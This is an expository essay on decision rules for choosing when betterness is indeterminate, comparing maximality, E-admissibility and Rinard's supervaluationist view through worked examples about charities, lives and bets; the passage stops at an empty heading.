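# Decision rules for choosing when it is indeterminate which option is better

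## What it means for betterness to be indeterminate

Theories of rational choice usually assume a complete ranking, in which one of any two options is better or the two are equally good, and a rational person takes an option that no other option beats. Some options do not seem to be ranked this way. A person may know a great deal about two careers and find that neither is clearly better, though it would also be wrong to call them equally good. A decision rule specifies which of the available options a person may choose, given the facts about which are better than which. There is little dispute about the rule when the ranking is complete, but philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several rules for incomplete rankings. These rules differ in what they permit, in what they imply for gambles, and in whether a person who follows them through a series of choices can end up with something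 worse than she could have had. The designer of an AI system meant to promote people's welfare faces the same problem if "welfare" has no single exact meaning.

Much of the literature calls such failures of comparison "incommensurability". Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace interest in them back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's side to its diagonal, and credit the legal philosopher Joseph Raz with shaping the present debate in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, James Griffin also applied the word to "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. Trumping gives a definite ranking, so it doesn't cause the problem for choice that gaps in a ranking do.

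### The small-improvement test

Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, takes from Miriam Schoenfield the case of a donor who must choose between giving a box of goods to an arts charity and giving it to a homeless charity. The case is a good one because the donor need not be ignorant of anything, including how much her goods would help each cause. But as Williams (2017) puts it in *Indeterminate Oughts*, there is no fact about how much extra artistic activity among poor children is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough.

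Perhaps, then, the two donations are simply tied? Ties behave differently. Suppose the donor has settled on a charity and has only to decide whether to pay by Visa or by Mastercard. If Visa now adds half a percent to the donation, she would be foolish not to use Visa, since any small advantage breaks a tie. Improve the arts donation slightly, on the other hand, and a donor who was torn before is still torn. Andersson and Herlitz set out the reasoning, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument, in roughly these steps, where X+ is a slightly improved version of X:

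1. X is not better than Y, and Y is not better than X.
2. X+ is better than X.
3. X+ is not better than Y.
4. Therefore X and Y are not equally good.

The last step needs the principle that if X+ is better than X, and X is exactly as good as Y, then X+ is better than Y. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, counts this as a principle of logic, and few people have wanted to give it up. The premises are easier to dispute. Someone who judges that the improved arts donation is "not better" than the homeless donation may only mean that it is not clearly better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, therefore objects that the argument does not distinguish options that cannot be compared from options whose comparison is vague. His objection still allows the weaker conclusion that the two donations are not clearly equal and neither is clearly better, which is enough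 here.

### Precisifications

In Williams's simple model, the overall value of a donation is *w* times the good it does for the arts plus (1 − *w*) times the good it does in relieving suffering. The arts donation does 20 units of good for the arts and nothing for suffering, while the homeless donation does 25 units for suffering and nothing for the arts. Some weights are plainly wrong, such as 1, which would mean that suffering counts for nothing, and 0, which would mean that art counts for nothing. But no single weight is plainly right, and Williams supposes that no weight from 0.4 to 0.6 can be ruled out. The homeless donation is better at a weight of 0.4, by 15 to 8, but the arts donation is better at 0.6, by 12 to 10.

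Adding a sweetener worth one unit to the arts donation changes the scores to 9 against 15 at one end of the range and 13 against 10 at the other, so the order still depends on the weight. The weight at which the two donations score equally falls from about 0.56 to about 0.53, which is still inside the range. Only a sweetener of more than 7 units would put the arts donation ahead on every weight, so the model also accounts for the fact that a large enough improvement decides a hard choice.

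Each weight in the model is one way of making "better" exact. Any such way is called a *precisification* (Broome calls it a "sharpening") and is represented by a *value function*, which assigns a number to every option. A precisification is *admissible* if it respects all the clear cases. Weights of 0 and 1 are not admissible because they get some clear cases wrong. The definitions below use *v* for a value function.

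- X is *determinately better* than Y if and only if *v*(X) > *v*(Y) on every admissible precisification.
- X and Y are *determinately equal* if and only if *v*(X) = *v*(Y) on every admissible precisification.
- It is *indeterminate* whether X is better than Y if and only if *v*(X) > *v*(Y) on some admissible precisifications and not on others.

It can be indeterminate whether X is better than Y even if no precisification ranks Y above X. This happens when X scores higher than Y on some precisifications and the same on the rest. A *sweetening* of X, written X+, scores slightly higher than X on every precisification, so it is determinately better than X.

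These definitions apply a theory of vagueness called *supervaluationism*. On this theory, a statement containing a vague word is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word exact, determinately false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. On each weight, either one donation scores higher than the other or they score the same. So it is determinately true that either the arts donation is better, the homeless donation is better, or they are equal, although none of the three is determinately true by itself. This looks odd at first, but Broome likens it to the law of excluded middle. A man with a borderline amount of hair is either bald or not bald wherever one draws the line, yet he is neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald.

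Determinate betterness is transitive, because each value function ranks options transitively, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is determinately better therefore has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good.

### From one vague word to a set of functions

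Betterness can be indeterminate because a single word has several acceptable interpretations, as well as because two goods lack an exchange rate, as with the charities. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists identify it with pleasure, desire theorists with a person's getting what she wants, and objective-list theorists with a list of goods, such as friendship or accomplishment, that benefit her whether or not she enjoys them. If one of these theories is the truth about well-being, the disagreement between them creates no indeterminacy, though we may be unable to tell which theory is true. But suppose that the ordinary concept fits more than one theory about equally well, and that nothing else picks out a single one. Then each fitting theory is a precisification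 with its own value function over lives, and "better for her" corresponds to a set of functions instead of one. *Well-Being and Pluralism* (Mitchell and Alexandrova 2020) comes near to this view when it urges philosophers and scientists to accommodate the diversity of well-being "both as a concept and as an object of inquiry", though a pluralist need not express that diversity as a set of numerical functions.

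Decision theorists had already used sets of functions to model belief. On the orthodox view, a rational person's degrees of belief form a single probability function. The alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) surveys, uses a set of probability functions instead. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet that pays 1 on red therefore has an expected value (its payoffs weighted by their probabilities) of 1/3 on every function, while the expected value of the same bet on blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Neither bet is better on every function. Raising the prize on red to 1.1 increases that bet's expected value to about 0.37, which is still within the range for blue, so the small-improvement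 test gives the same result as it did for the charities.

Both settings involve a set of functions that each score every option, and the ranking of the options varies from function to function. Philosophers who write about indeterminate value can therefore borrow rules devised for sets of probabilities. But the two sets have different sources. The urn contains a definite number of blue marbles, and counting them would make all of a person's probability functions agree on the chance of drawing blue. No similar procedure would settle how much weight to give art relative to shelter.

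### How indeterminacy differs from uncertainty

Williams (2017) illustrates the difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy with two cases. In the first, a man half remembers a party at which he may have promised Mary his vote. He either promised or did not, and another guest might be able to tell him which. In the second, he remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly sober enough to bind himself nor clearly too drunk. He knows all the underlying facts and they do not settle whether he promised, so a recording of the evening would not help. Hard comparisons of value resemble the second case. Andersson and Herlitz remark that Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, could not have learned from friends or experts whether patriotic duties outweigh filial ones.

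The small-improvement test cannot by itself show that betterness is indeterminate. A person might also still hesitate after one option was slightly improved if there were a definite ranking that they didn't know. Some philosophers hold that all vagueness is ignorance of this sort, about a sharp line that nobody can find. Peter Walley, a statistician who worked on sets of probabilities, drew the corresponding distinction for belief, between a correct but unknown probability and an indeterminate one.

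### Vagueness or parity

Philosophers who think such cases involve more than ignorance disagree about what they involve. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) describes the account that Raz made standard, on which it is false that X is better, false that Y is better, and false that they are equal. Broome holds that it is indeterminate which of these relations obtains. He compares an adventurous career with a range of secure ones that differ only in salary. The secure career is better at the top of the range and the adventurous one is better at the bottom, but there is no determinate answer in a zone in between. Broome argues that if "the secure career is better" were false throughout this zone, rather than indeterminate, there would have to be an exact salary at which it changed from true to false. He finds it incredible that there is a boundary nobody could detect.

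Broome's argument for the sharp boundary relies on his collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Luke Elson gives a counterexample in which he prefers, for his holidays, any large country to any country that is not large, and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case. So it is false that Ireland is better for his purposes and not false that France is, yet France is not definitely better. In Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome concedes that the principle has exceptions and puts more weight on gradation. As the salary rises through the zone, the secure career seems to come steadily closer to being better, as one would expect if the zone consists of vagueness.

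Ruth Chang rejects both accounts. In *The possibility of parity* (2002) she argues that two items can be *on a par*, a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. Part of her case starts with a terrible novelist, who is clearly worse than a fine poet and therefore comparable with the poet. If the novelist then improves in small steps, each in one respect, Chang thinks no step could make the pair incomparable, so a good novelist is comparable with the poet too. If neither is better and they are not equally good, some further relation must hold between them. Other philosophers have questioned whether the argument is sound, and it fails if a small step can make a comparable pair incomparable.

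Chang objects to Broome, in her own chapter of the same volume, that a person can settle a vague question by fiat. She can decide to count a borderline man as bald, and nothing remains to ask. But declaring investment banking a better career than interior design does not settle whether it is. Williams replies that this remaining perplexity depends on the stakes. He imagines that Alpha will step into a machine and Omega will step out, and that it will be indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha must choose whether Omega or a stranger does forced labour, and Omega's labour would be twice as hard and twice as long. Alpha should choose Omega for the labour if she is Omega, and the stranger if she is not. There is no fact of the matter, yet flipping a coin seems callous, and whether she chose rightly remains an open question afterwards. Chang answers that the stakes do not matter,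 since a teacher who declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled that trivial question either.

Broome's side of this dispute speaks of precisifications, but the parity side can use a similar structure. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity in terms of preference: two items are on a par if and only if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. A set of permissible preference rankings can then play much the same role as Broome's set of value functions.

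### Five lives

The simplest model of indeterminate well-being has two admissible precisifications. On one, a life goes better the more felt happiness it contains, and on the other, it goes better the more the person living it accomplishes. Suppose someone can give a person one of the following lives and wants to choose the best one for her.

| Life | Score for felt happiness | Score for accomplishment |
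|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 11 | 1 |
| B+ | 1 | 11 |

A is a very pleasant life in which the person achieves almost nothing, B is a joyless life of great achievement, and C has a modest amount of each. A+ and B+ are sweetened versions of A and B, with one more point in both columns.

Only two of the ten pairs are determinately ranked, with A+ better than A and B+ better than B. In every other pair, each life scores higher in one column. A and B pass the small-improvement test, since A+ scores 11 to B's 0 on happiness but 1 to B's 10 on accomplishment. No life in the table is determinately better than C, although C comes first in neither column. A scores higher than C on happiness and B scores higher than C on accomplishment, and improving either of them leaves its comparison with C indeterminate.

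Determinate betterness depends only on comparisons within a column. The definitions don't specify whether ten points of happiness are worth as much as ten points of accomplishment. A rule that added the columns together would have to assume an exchange rate, and the donor with the box of goods could not find one.

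## Rejecting what is worse on every precisification, and choosing what is best on at least one

Someone who can give a person life A, life B or life C cannot simply choose the best one, because none is determinately best. Most work on such choices starts from two rules. *Maximality* permits every option that is not dominated. An option is dominated if another available option is determinately better. *E-admissibility* permits an option if and only if it is best on at least one admissible precisification. Let *S* be the menu of available options and *V* the set of admissible value functions.

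- **Maximality** permits X if and only if, for every Y in *S*, there is some *v* in *V* with *v*(X) ≥ *v*(Y).
- **E-admissibility** permits X if and only if there is some *v* in *V* such that, for every Y in *S*, *v*(X) ≥ *v*(Y).

The conditions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Maximality requires that, for every rival, there is a value function in *V* on which X does at least as well, and the function may differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single function on which X does at least as well as all its rivals. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, and the rules agree on any menu of two options, where there is only one rival. They also agree when *V* contains just one function, since both then choose whatever scores highest.

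The rules grew out of work on sets of probability functions, where *v*(X) is the expected value of a bet X under one function in the set. According to *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003), Isaac Levi formulated E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation"), and Savage had earlier defended a forerunner of it for group decisions. Walley named maximality, which others had already studied under different names. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively credits the rule to Amartya Sen in 1970. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) carries E-admissibility over from probability to indeterminacy. He calls it *Caprice*, Brian Weatherson's name for it, and leaves out Levi's second step of choosing among the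 surviving options by their worst cases.

On the menu of lives, A scores 10 for felt happiness and 0 for accomplishment, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. Maximality forbids any life that scores lower than another life on both measures. Each of the three scores higher than each of the others on one measure, so maximality permits them all. E-admissibility permits only the lives that score highest on at least one measure. It therefore permits A and B but forbids C, although it would permit C if either A or B were missing.

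On each precisification, some available life is better than C: A if happiness is what counts, and B if accomplishment is. In supervaluationist terms, it is determinately true that some available life is better than C, although no particular life is determinately better. Forbidding C may seem harsh when no particular life is determinately better, but E-admissibility rejects C because something better is available on every precisification. Maximality rejects C only if a particular life is determinately better.

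### Whether to admit mixtures of the two functions

C is best in neither column, but precisifications between the two columns could also be admissible. Suppose every weighted average of the two functions is admissible, with weight *w* on happiness and 1 − *w* on accomplishment. A then scores 10*w*, B scores 10(1 − *w*), and C scores 4 at every weight. The better of A and B always scores at least 5, with the minimum at *w* = 0.5, so C is never best and E-admissibility still forbids it.

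The result changes if we replace C with a more attractive compromise, D, which scores 6 for happiness and 6 for accomplishment. If the only admissible functions are the original two, E-admissibility forbids D, because A scores 10 on one and B scores 10 on the other. It would forbid even a life that scored 9.9 on both. If the averages are admissible too, E-admissibility permits D, which is best at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Maximality permits D either way. Adding averages never changes what maximality permits, because an option that scores higher than another on two functions also scores higher on every average of them.

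Anyone who uses E-admissibility has to decide whether the set of precisifications should be *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The full set of averages allows every exchange rate between happiness and accomplishment, so averaging doesn't assume a particular one. Doubling all the happiness scores would change which weight goes with which ranking, but the set would still contain the same rankings.

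For sets of probability functions, convexity often follows from the kind of information people have. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, represents a person's beliefs by lower limits on the expected values of bets, and the probability functions that respect such limits always form a convex set. If all she knows about a coin is that the chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%, she has no reason to exclude 50%. Some critics reject convexity even for probabilities. Schervish and colleagues assume that the decision-maker's values for outcomes are determinate because they take convexity to be uncontroversial in that case, and they note that one representation theorem for incomplete preferences does not require convexity when values vary as well. In the choice between A, B and C, it is the values that vary.

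Williams thinks insisting on convexity would be "utterly ad hoc" for indeterminacy. His main example is again Alpha and Omega, where there is no fact about whether they are one person. On one way of making "same person" exact, Alpha should be certain that he will survive, and on the other he should be certain that he won't. Averaging these gives a degree of belief of 0.5. That would suit someone who thought there was a fact about his survival and considered both answers equally likely, but it doesn't correspond to any way of making the phrase exact. By the same reasoning, a theory on which well-being is half happiness and half accomplishment is a third theory, which belongs in the set only if it fits the ordinary concept about as well as its two rivals do. Perhaps it does, but this doesn't follow from the fact that both rivals fit.

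Sometimes the weights themselves are indeterminate, and the set is then convex without any further assumption. The donor choosing between an arts charity and a homeless charity could not rule out any weight on art from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose a third charity would do 11.5 units of good of each kind, and so scores 11.5 at every weight. The homeless charity scores 15 at a weight of 0.4 and the arts charity scores 12 at 0.6, so the third charity is not best at either end of the range. But it is best at weights from 0.54 to 0.575, which are themselves admissible, so E-admissibility permits her to choose it.

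Williams accepts that his view rules out compromises. In his example, a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that if the patient is alive, the excellent treatment is worth 10, the mediocre one 8, and no treatment 0. If the patient is dead, treatment only wastes money that could have helped others, so the excellent treatment is worth −4, the mediocre one −1, and no treatment 0. A doctor who did not know whether the patient was alive, and thought the two equally likely, should give the mediocre treatment, which has an expected value of 3.5 against 3 for the excellent one. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, and the set contains only the two precisifications, the mediocre treatment is best on neither. E-admissibility then forbids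 it and permits either of the others, which many people will find hard to accept. Maximality permits all three options.

### The coin flip that beats C

Suppose the person choosing between the lives can also toss a fair coin, giving A on heads and B on tails. On the happiness function the toss is worth half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5, and on the accomplishment function it is also worth 5. C is worth 4 on both. The toss is therefore determinately better than C, though neither A nor B is determinately better than C. A biased coin would also be determinately better than C if the chance of A were between 0.4 and 0.6.

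Maximality misses this because it compares C with one rival at a time, and C scores higher than each rival in one column. A graph with happiness on the horizontal axis and accomplishment on the vertical axis shows the general point. Lotteries between A and B fill the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), with C below the line and D above it. If some lottery over the available lives lies above and to the right of a life X, then X is not best on any weighting. The lottery scores higher than X on every weighting, and its score is an average of the scores of the lives in it, so at least one of those lives must also score higher than X. If no lottery lies there, some straight line through X separates the lotteries from the region above and to the right of X, and the slope of that line gives a weighting on which X scores at least as high as every available life.

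Schervish and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for bets on any finite number of states. (When the theorem is applied to lives, the value functions serve as the states and their weights as the probabilities.) Suppose that the set of probability functions is convex and that an option is not E-admissible. Then some mixture of the E-admissible options has a higher expected value on every function in the set, provided that the set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, or that the set is open and the menu finite. Troffaes proves the converse, that no mixture can have a higher expected value than an E-admissible option on every function, and this holds for any set. So for a closed convex set, an option is E-admissible if and only if no mixture of the available options is determinately better than it, and if the menu already contains all the mixtures, maximality and E-admissibility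 permit the same options. Schervish and colleagues credit this last result to Walley. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) mentions a lemma in game theory that David Pearce published in 1984, which concerns when a strategy that is never a best reply must do worse than some random mixture of other strategies, whatever the other players do.

The conditions matter. The two original functions alone do not form a convex set, and D is best on neither of them even though no lottery over A and B beats it on both. Schervish and colleagues give an example for the boundary condition, using three bets over three states. The first pays 0.2 in every state, the second pays 1, 0 and 0, and the third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. Their set of probability functions is convex but includes only part of its boundary, and one of the functions it leaves out gives all three bets an expected value of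 0.2. Without that function, the third bet is never best, though no mixture of the other two beats it on every function in the set. Adding the function makes the third bet tie for best there, so it becomes E-admissible. Maximality permits the third bet with or without that function. A choice between lives is unlikely to depend on a single function at the edge of the set, so the example matters mainly to the theory of what a person's choices can reveal about her set of functions.

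One could also use the theorem to avoid the dispute about convexity, by keeping just the two original functions and rejecting an option if and only if some lottery over the available options is determinately better. This rule forbids C and permits D, exactly as E-admissibility does on the mixed set, without requiring the claim that a half-and-half theory is an acceptable reading of "well-being". It does require accepting that a lottery's value on each precisification is its expected value, and that a lottery can count against an option even if nobody has offered it.

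Bradley questions the second of these assumptions. He asks why it should matter to a choice among A, B and C that C would be a poor choice from a larger menu. The merits of the coin toss seem irrelevant if it is not available. If it is available, it belongs on the menu, and maximality then forbids C without E-admissibility. The coin's advantage over C is also odd because it disappears once the coin has landed. The person then has A or B to give, and neither is determinately better than C.

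Adding the toss to the menu does not always make the rules agree, because E-admissibility may forbid the toss too. In a case Williams discusses, a broker offers Alpha an investment that would pay Omega handsomely but cost Alpha his farewell party. Investing is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't, while refusing is worth 10 if he is and −90 if he isn't. The broker also offers to decide by tossing a fair coin, and will pay Alpha a little to agree, so the toss is worth 56 or −94. Investing is better than the toss on one precisification and refusing is better on the other, so E-admissibility forbids Alpha to accept the toss, even though he may invest and may refuse. D has the same structure, since it scores one point more than a fair toss between A and B on each function. Williams sees no argument that the verdict is wrong, and he distinguishes choosing to toss a coin from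 choosing an option at random, which his theory allows. But people who face hard choices do sometimes toss coins, and it is not obvious that they are wrong to do so, particularly if someone is paying them.

### Six bets on one coin

Troffaes compares the rules on a larger menu of bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The expected value of each bet changes linearly with the chance of heads, so a bet that is better than another at both ends of the range is better throughout.

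| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 28% | Expected value at 70% | Which rules permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | both |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | both |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | both |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | neither |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality only |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | neither |

Bet 5 dominates bet 4 and bet 1 dominates bet 6, so maximality permits the remaining four. Bet 2 has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 2/5, bet 3 if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and bet 1 if it is above 2/3. Bet 5 is never best, so E-admissibility rejects it. Choosing bet 2 with a probability of 20% and bet 3 with a probability of 80% is better than bet 5, because it gives an expected payment of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes tentatively concludes that bet 5 should not count as optimal,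 and he considers it an advantage of E-admissibility over maximality that it avoids this kind of argument.

However, the lottery improves on bet 5 by only 0.05, and someone who takes it gives up a guaranteed 2.35 for a gamble that may pay nothing. Troffaes assumes that the payments measure everything she cares about, in which case this would not matter. In a choice between lives, it is less clear that a small gain in expected value on each precisification is a reason to give up a guaranteed compromise.

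### Rejecting options and endorsing them

Bradley's case for maximality begins with a question about what permitting an option means. A rule might *endorse* the options it permits, so that a person should be equally happy with any of them, or it might only *reject* the others as flawed. He illustrates rejection with a vegetarian who rules out every dish that contains meat. She need not consider the remaining dishes equally good, and she may have a favourite.

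On this distinction, maximality and E-admissibility can at best be rules for rejecting. Both permit A and B when these are the only options. If A+ is added, both rules forbid A, because A+ is determinately better, but still permit B. This is the small-improvement test applied to what a person may choose. Bradley constructs an example with the same payoffs and concludes that the principle "if one permitted option drops out, they all should" makes sense only when a single scale measures the options.

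He then asks which consistency conditions a rule for rejecting options should meet. One is that an option a person may choose from a menu should still be permitted after some of the other options are removed. Maximality and E-admissibility both meet this condition. Another, which he calls union consistency, is that an option permitted in each of two menus should be permitted when the menus are combined. If a diner may choose steak from steak and fish, and from steak and chicken, she should be allowed to choose it from all three. Maximality satisfies union consistency because it compares options in pairs, and combining the menus doesn't change those comparisons. E-admissibility violates it. Bradley's example is a coin of unknown bias and three bets, one that wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, one that does the reverse, and one that pays nothing. The bet that pays nothing is E-admissible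 against either of the others alone but not when all three are available, and the same is true of C with A and B.

A defender of E-admissibility can explain why C is permissible against A alone and against B alone, but not against both. C is better than A if well-being is accomplishment, and better than B if well-being is happiness. The two permissions rest on different readings of "well-being", and no single reading makes C the best of the three. The steak example is persuasive because we imagine that the diner has the same reason for choosing steak in both cases. So the violation counts against E-admissibility only for someone who already thinks that a person may defend one option on several readings at once, and the two rules disagree about whether a person may do this.

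Bradley also defends maximality without relying on examples, by proving that any rule that never permits a dominated option permits only maximal ones. Maximality is thus the least demanding rule that respects dominance, and every other such rule rejects options on some further ground. E-admissibility and the other rules Bradley examines all do this, but he thinks each has some flaw, so maximality "seems hard to improve on". In his view, a reasonable choice must be maximal, but not every maximal option is a reasonable choice.

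### The charge that maximality permits too much

Suppose the options include, besides A and B, a life that scores 0.1 for happiness and 0.1 for accomplishment. This life beats A on accomplishment, by 0.1 to 0, and beats B on happiness by the same margin, so maximality permits it. Yet hardly anyone would think it acceptable to give someone a life with almost nothing good in it when a very happy life and a very accomplished one are both available. E-admissibility forbids choosing this life, whether or not the set contains the averages.

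Maximality can also permit a lottery between two options that it forbids. Suppose the menu contains A, B, a slightly worse version of A that scores 9 and −1, a slightly worse version of B that scores −1 and 9, and a fair coin toss between the two worse versions. Maximality forbids both worse versions, because A dominates the first and B dominates the second. But it permits the toss, which is worth 4 on each function, the same as C. Schervish and colleagues point out that E-admissibility never permits a lottery between two options it forbids. On each function, something else on the menu beats both options, and the lottery's expected value cannot exceed the higher of their two scores. A defender of maximality could answer that anyone who can toss a coin between the worse versions can also toss one between A and B. That would add a better toss to the menu, and maximality would then forbid the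 worse one. This answer works when the person controls the coin, but not when someone else has fixed the menu.

Bradley makes a related complaint about maximality, which also applies to E-admissibility. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays 1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus 0.01 whatever happens. If the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 0.5 and the second about 0.011. The second is better only if the chance of heads is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999, but that is enough to make it both maximal and E-admissible. Bradley calls such an option "almost dominated" and regrets that maximality cannot exclude it.

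The same thing can happen with lives. Imagine one that scores 10.1 for happiness and −100 for accomplishment, perhaps because the person wrecks everything she attempts. E-admissibility permits this life alongside A, since it is best on the happiness function by a tenth of a point. Neither rule takes account of how much an option loses on the functions where it does badly. E-admissibility can therefore rule out compromises while permitting extremes, which is strange whether we are uncertain which readings of a word matter or the readings are all equally acceptable.

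Ties raise a smaller difficulty. A life that scores 10 for happiness and 1 for accomplishment ties with A on one function and beats it on the other. It is not determinately better than A, so both rules permit A as well. Bradley and Troffaes each fix this with an extra test. Troffaes first removes any bet if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, then applies either rule. Bradley rejects any option if another is at least as good on every function and better on some. He builds this test into maximality, but for E-admissibility he applies it afterwards, to the E-admissible options. Applied to lives, either test would rule out A, and few people would object.

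### Axioms for the two rules

One can evaluate each rule by asking whether the pattern of choices it would produce is reasonable, instead of testing it on examples. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) describes a person only by a *choice function*, which takes each finite menu and returns the options on it that she does not reject. The paper gives a set of conditions for each rule. A choice function meets the conditions for E-admissibility if and only if there is some set of probability functions from which E-admissibility would generate all her choices, and the conditions for maximality work in the same way. The conditions are stated without reference to probabilities, so anybody who finds them compelling has a reason to follow the corresponding rule.

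De Bock builds these conditions on the notion of a desirable bet, one that a person strictly prefers to the status quo. Doing nothing is not desirable, a bet that is sure to pay more than some positive amount is desirable, and adding desirable bets together or scaling them up gives another desirable bet. A person may also judge that at least one of several bets is desirable without being able to tell which. This captures the case against C. For someone who has C, swapping it for A or swapping it for B is an improvement on each precisification. She can therefore judge that at least one of the swaps is desirable, though she can't judge this of either swap in particular. A further, "Archimedean" condition requires desirability to have some margin. If at least one of several bets is strictly desirable, this remains true after she subtracts some small fixed amount from each of them.

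Bradley cites earlier work by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that axiomatised each rule separately, using axioms on a partial ranking of the options for maximality. His survey also describes two properties that distinguish the rules. Maximality depends only on pairwise comparisons, so anyone who knows what a person would permit from every pair of options can work out what she would permit from any menu. E-admissibility lacks this property, as C shows, but it satisfies a condition Bradley calls Mixing, which requires any option permissible on a menu to remain permissible when every lottery over the menu is added. C also shows that maximality violates Mixing. Bradley does not think that either property supports the rationality of the rule that has it.

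Under both rules, a lottery between two permitted options can be impermissible. When A, B and D are available, maximality permits all three. But a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 5 on each function, and D is worth 6. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between A and B therefore does something determinately worse than giving D, even though she was free to give either A or B.

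## Views on which it is indeterminate what is permitted

Maximality and E-admissibility both produce a definite list of permitted options from an indeterminate ranking. One might doubt that the list should be more definite than the ranking. Suppose a person ought to give someone the better of two lives, A and B, and it is indeterminate which is better. Then it seems indeterminate which she ought to give.

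Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, turns this thought into a decision rule. She wrote it for sets of probability functions, which she treats as an instance of supervaluationism about vagueness, but it works in the same way for value functions. On any single function, an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative scores higher. The rule then treats "permissible" like any other vague word:

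- An act that is permissible on every function is determinately permissible.
- An act that is impermissible on every function is determinately impermissible.
- If an act is permissible on some functions and impermissible on others, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible.

Suppose the menu is lives A, B and C. Only A is permissible on the happiness function, and only B on the accomplishment function. So C is determinately impermissible, while it is indeterminate whether A is permissible and indeterminate whether B is. If A+ is added to the menu, A becomes determinately impermissible and B's status does not change. No life on either menu is determinately permissible, because none has the highest score, or ties for it, on both functions.

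E-admissibility also rejects C and leaves A and B. In general, the E-admissible acts are exactly those that are not determinately impermissible. But E-admissibility counts an act as permissible if it is permissible on some function, so it implies that the person may give A and may also give B. On Rinard's view this is determinately false, because each function permits only one of the two. It is determinately true that exactly one is permissible, but there is no fact about which. (If every average of the two functions is admissible, A and B tie when the weights are equal, and on that one function she may give either.) If she gives A, she can tell herself that B would also have been fine if she follows E-admissibility, but not if she accepts the indeterminate view. The indeterminate view may therefore be closer to how a hard choice feels to the person who has made it.

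### Whether "indeterminate" is advice

Telling the donor that it is indeterminate which charity she may give her box of goods to doesn't seem to help her. Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, makes this objection using a bet. You can pay 35p for a ticket that returns £1 if a neighbour has a tin of sardines in her cupboard. If "your degree of belief" can mean 0.351 on one precisification and 0.349 on another, buying the ticket is best on the first and refusing it is best on the second. You must do one or the other, but neither is determinately rational. Mahtani thinks every decision problem should contain at least one act that is determinately rational.

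Rinard replies that her critics wrongly presuppose that a decision theory must classify each act as permissible or impermissible. If the set of functions represents a kind of vagueness, we should expect the rationality of some acts to be vague too.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is incomplete, since nobody faults an account of baldness for leaving some men unclassified. It is less satisfying as an answer to the donor, who has to do something with the box. Still, the rule gives her some guidance, because it forbids any option that is best on no function or that another option dominates. It leaves open only the choice between the two charities, which E-admissibility also leaves open, since it permits both. The two rules therefore exclude the same options, and the objection comes down to whether a person who must act is owed an assurance that her choice is permissible.

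Williams thinks the donor is owed advice she can follow. He distinguishes what a person objectively ought to do, given all the facts, from the decision ought, which is meant to provide such advice. A rule that makes it indeterminate how to act returns her to her original problem, and he thinks Rinard's proposal "intensifies" it. On his own account, a choice is permissible in the advice-giving sense if and only if it is not determinately impermissible in the objective sense. He argues that anyone who criticised the donor for choosing the arts charity would have to claim that she should have chosen the homeless charity, and so take a side on a question that has no determinate answer. A neutral observer would therefore have no grounds to criticise her.

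Mahtani also considers how a supervaluationist could still give advice. The rule "do what has the highest expected value" gives an indeterminate verdict when each precisification has its own expected values. But a supervaluationist can instead adopt E-admissibility, a rule about the precisifications themselves, which permits any option that is best on at least one of them. One can therefore consistently accept Rinard's verdicts as an account of what a person objectively ought to do and E-admissibility as advice.

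### The bower bird

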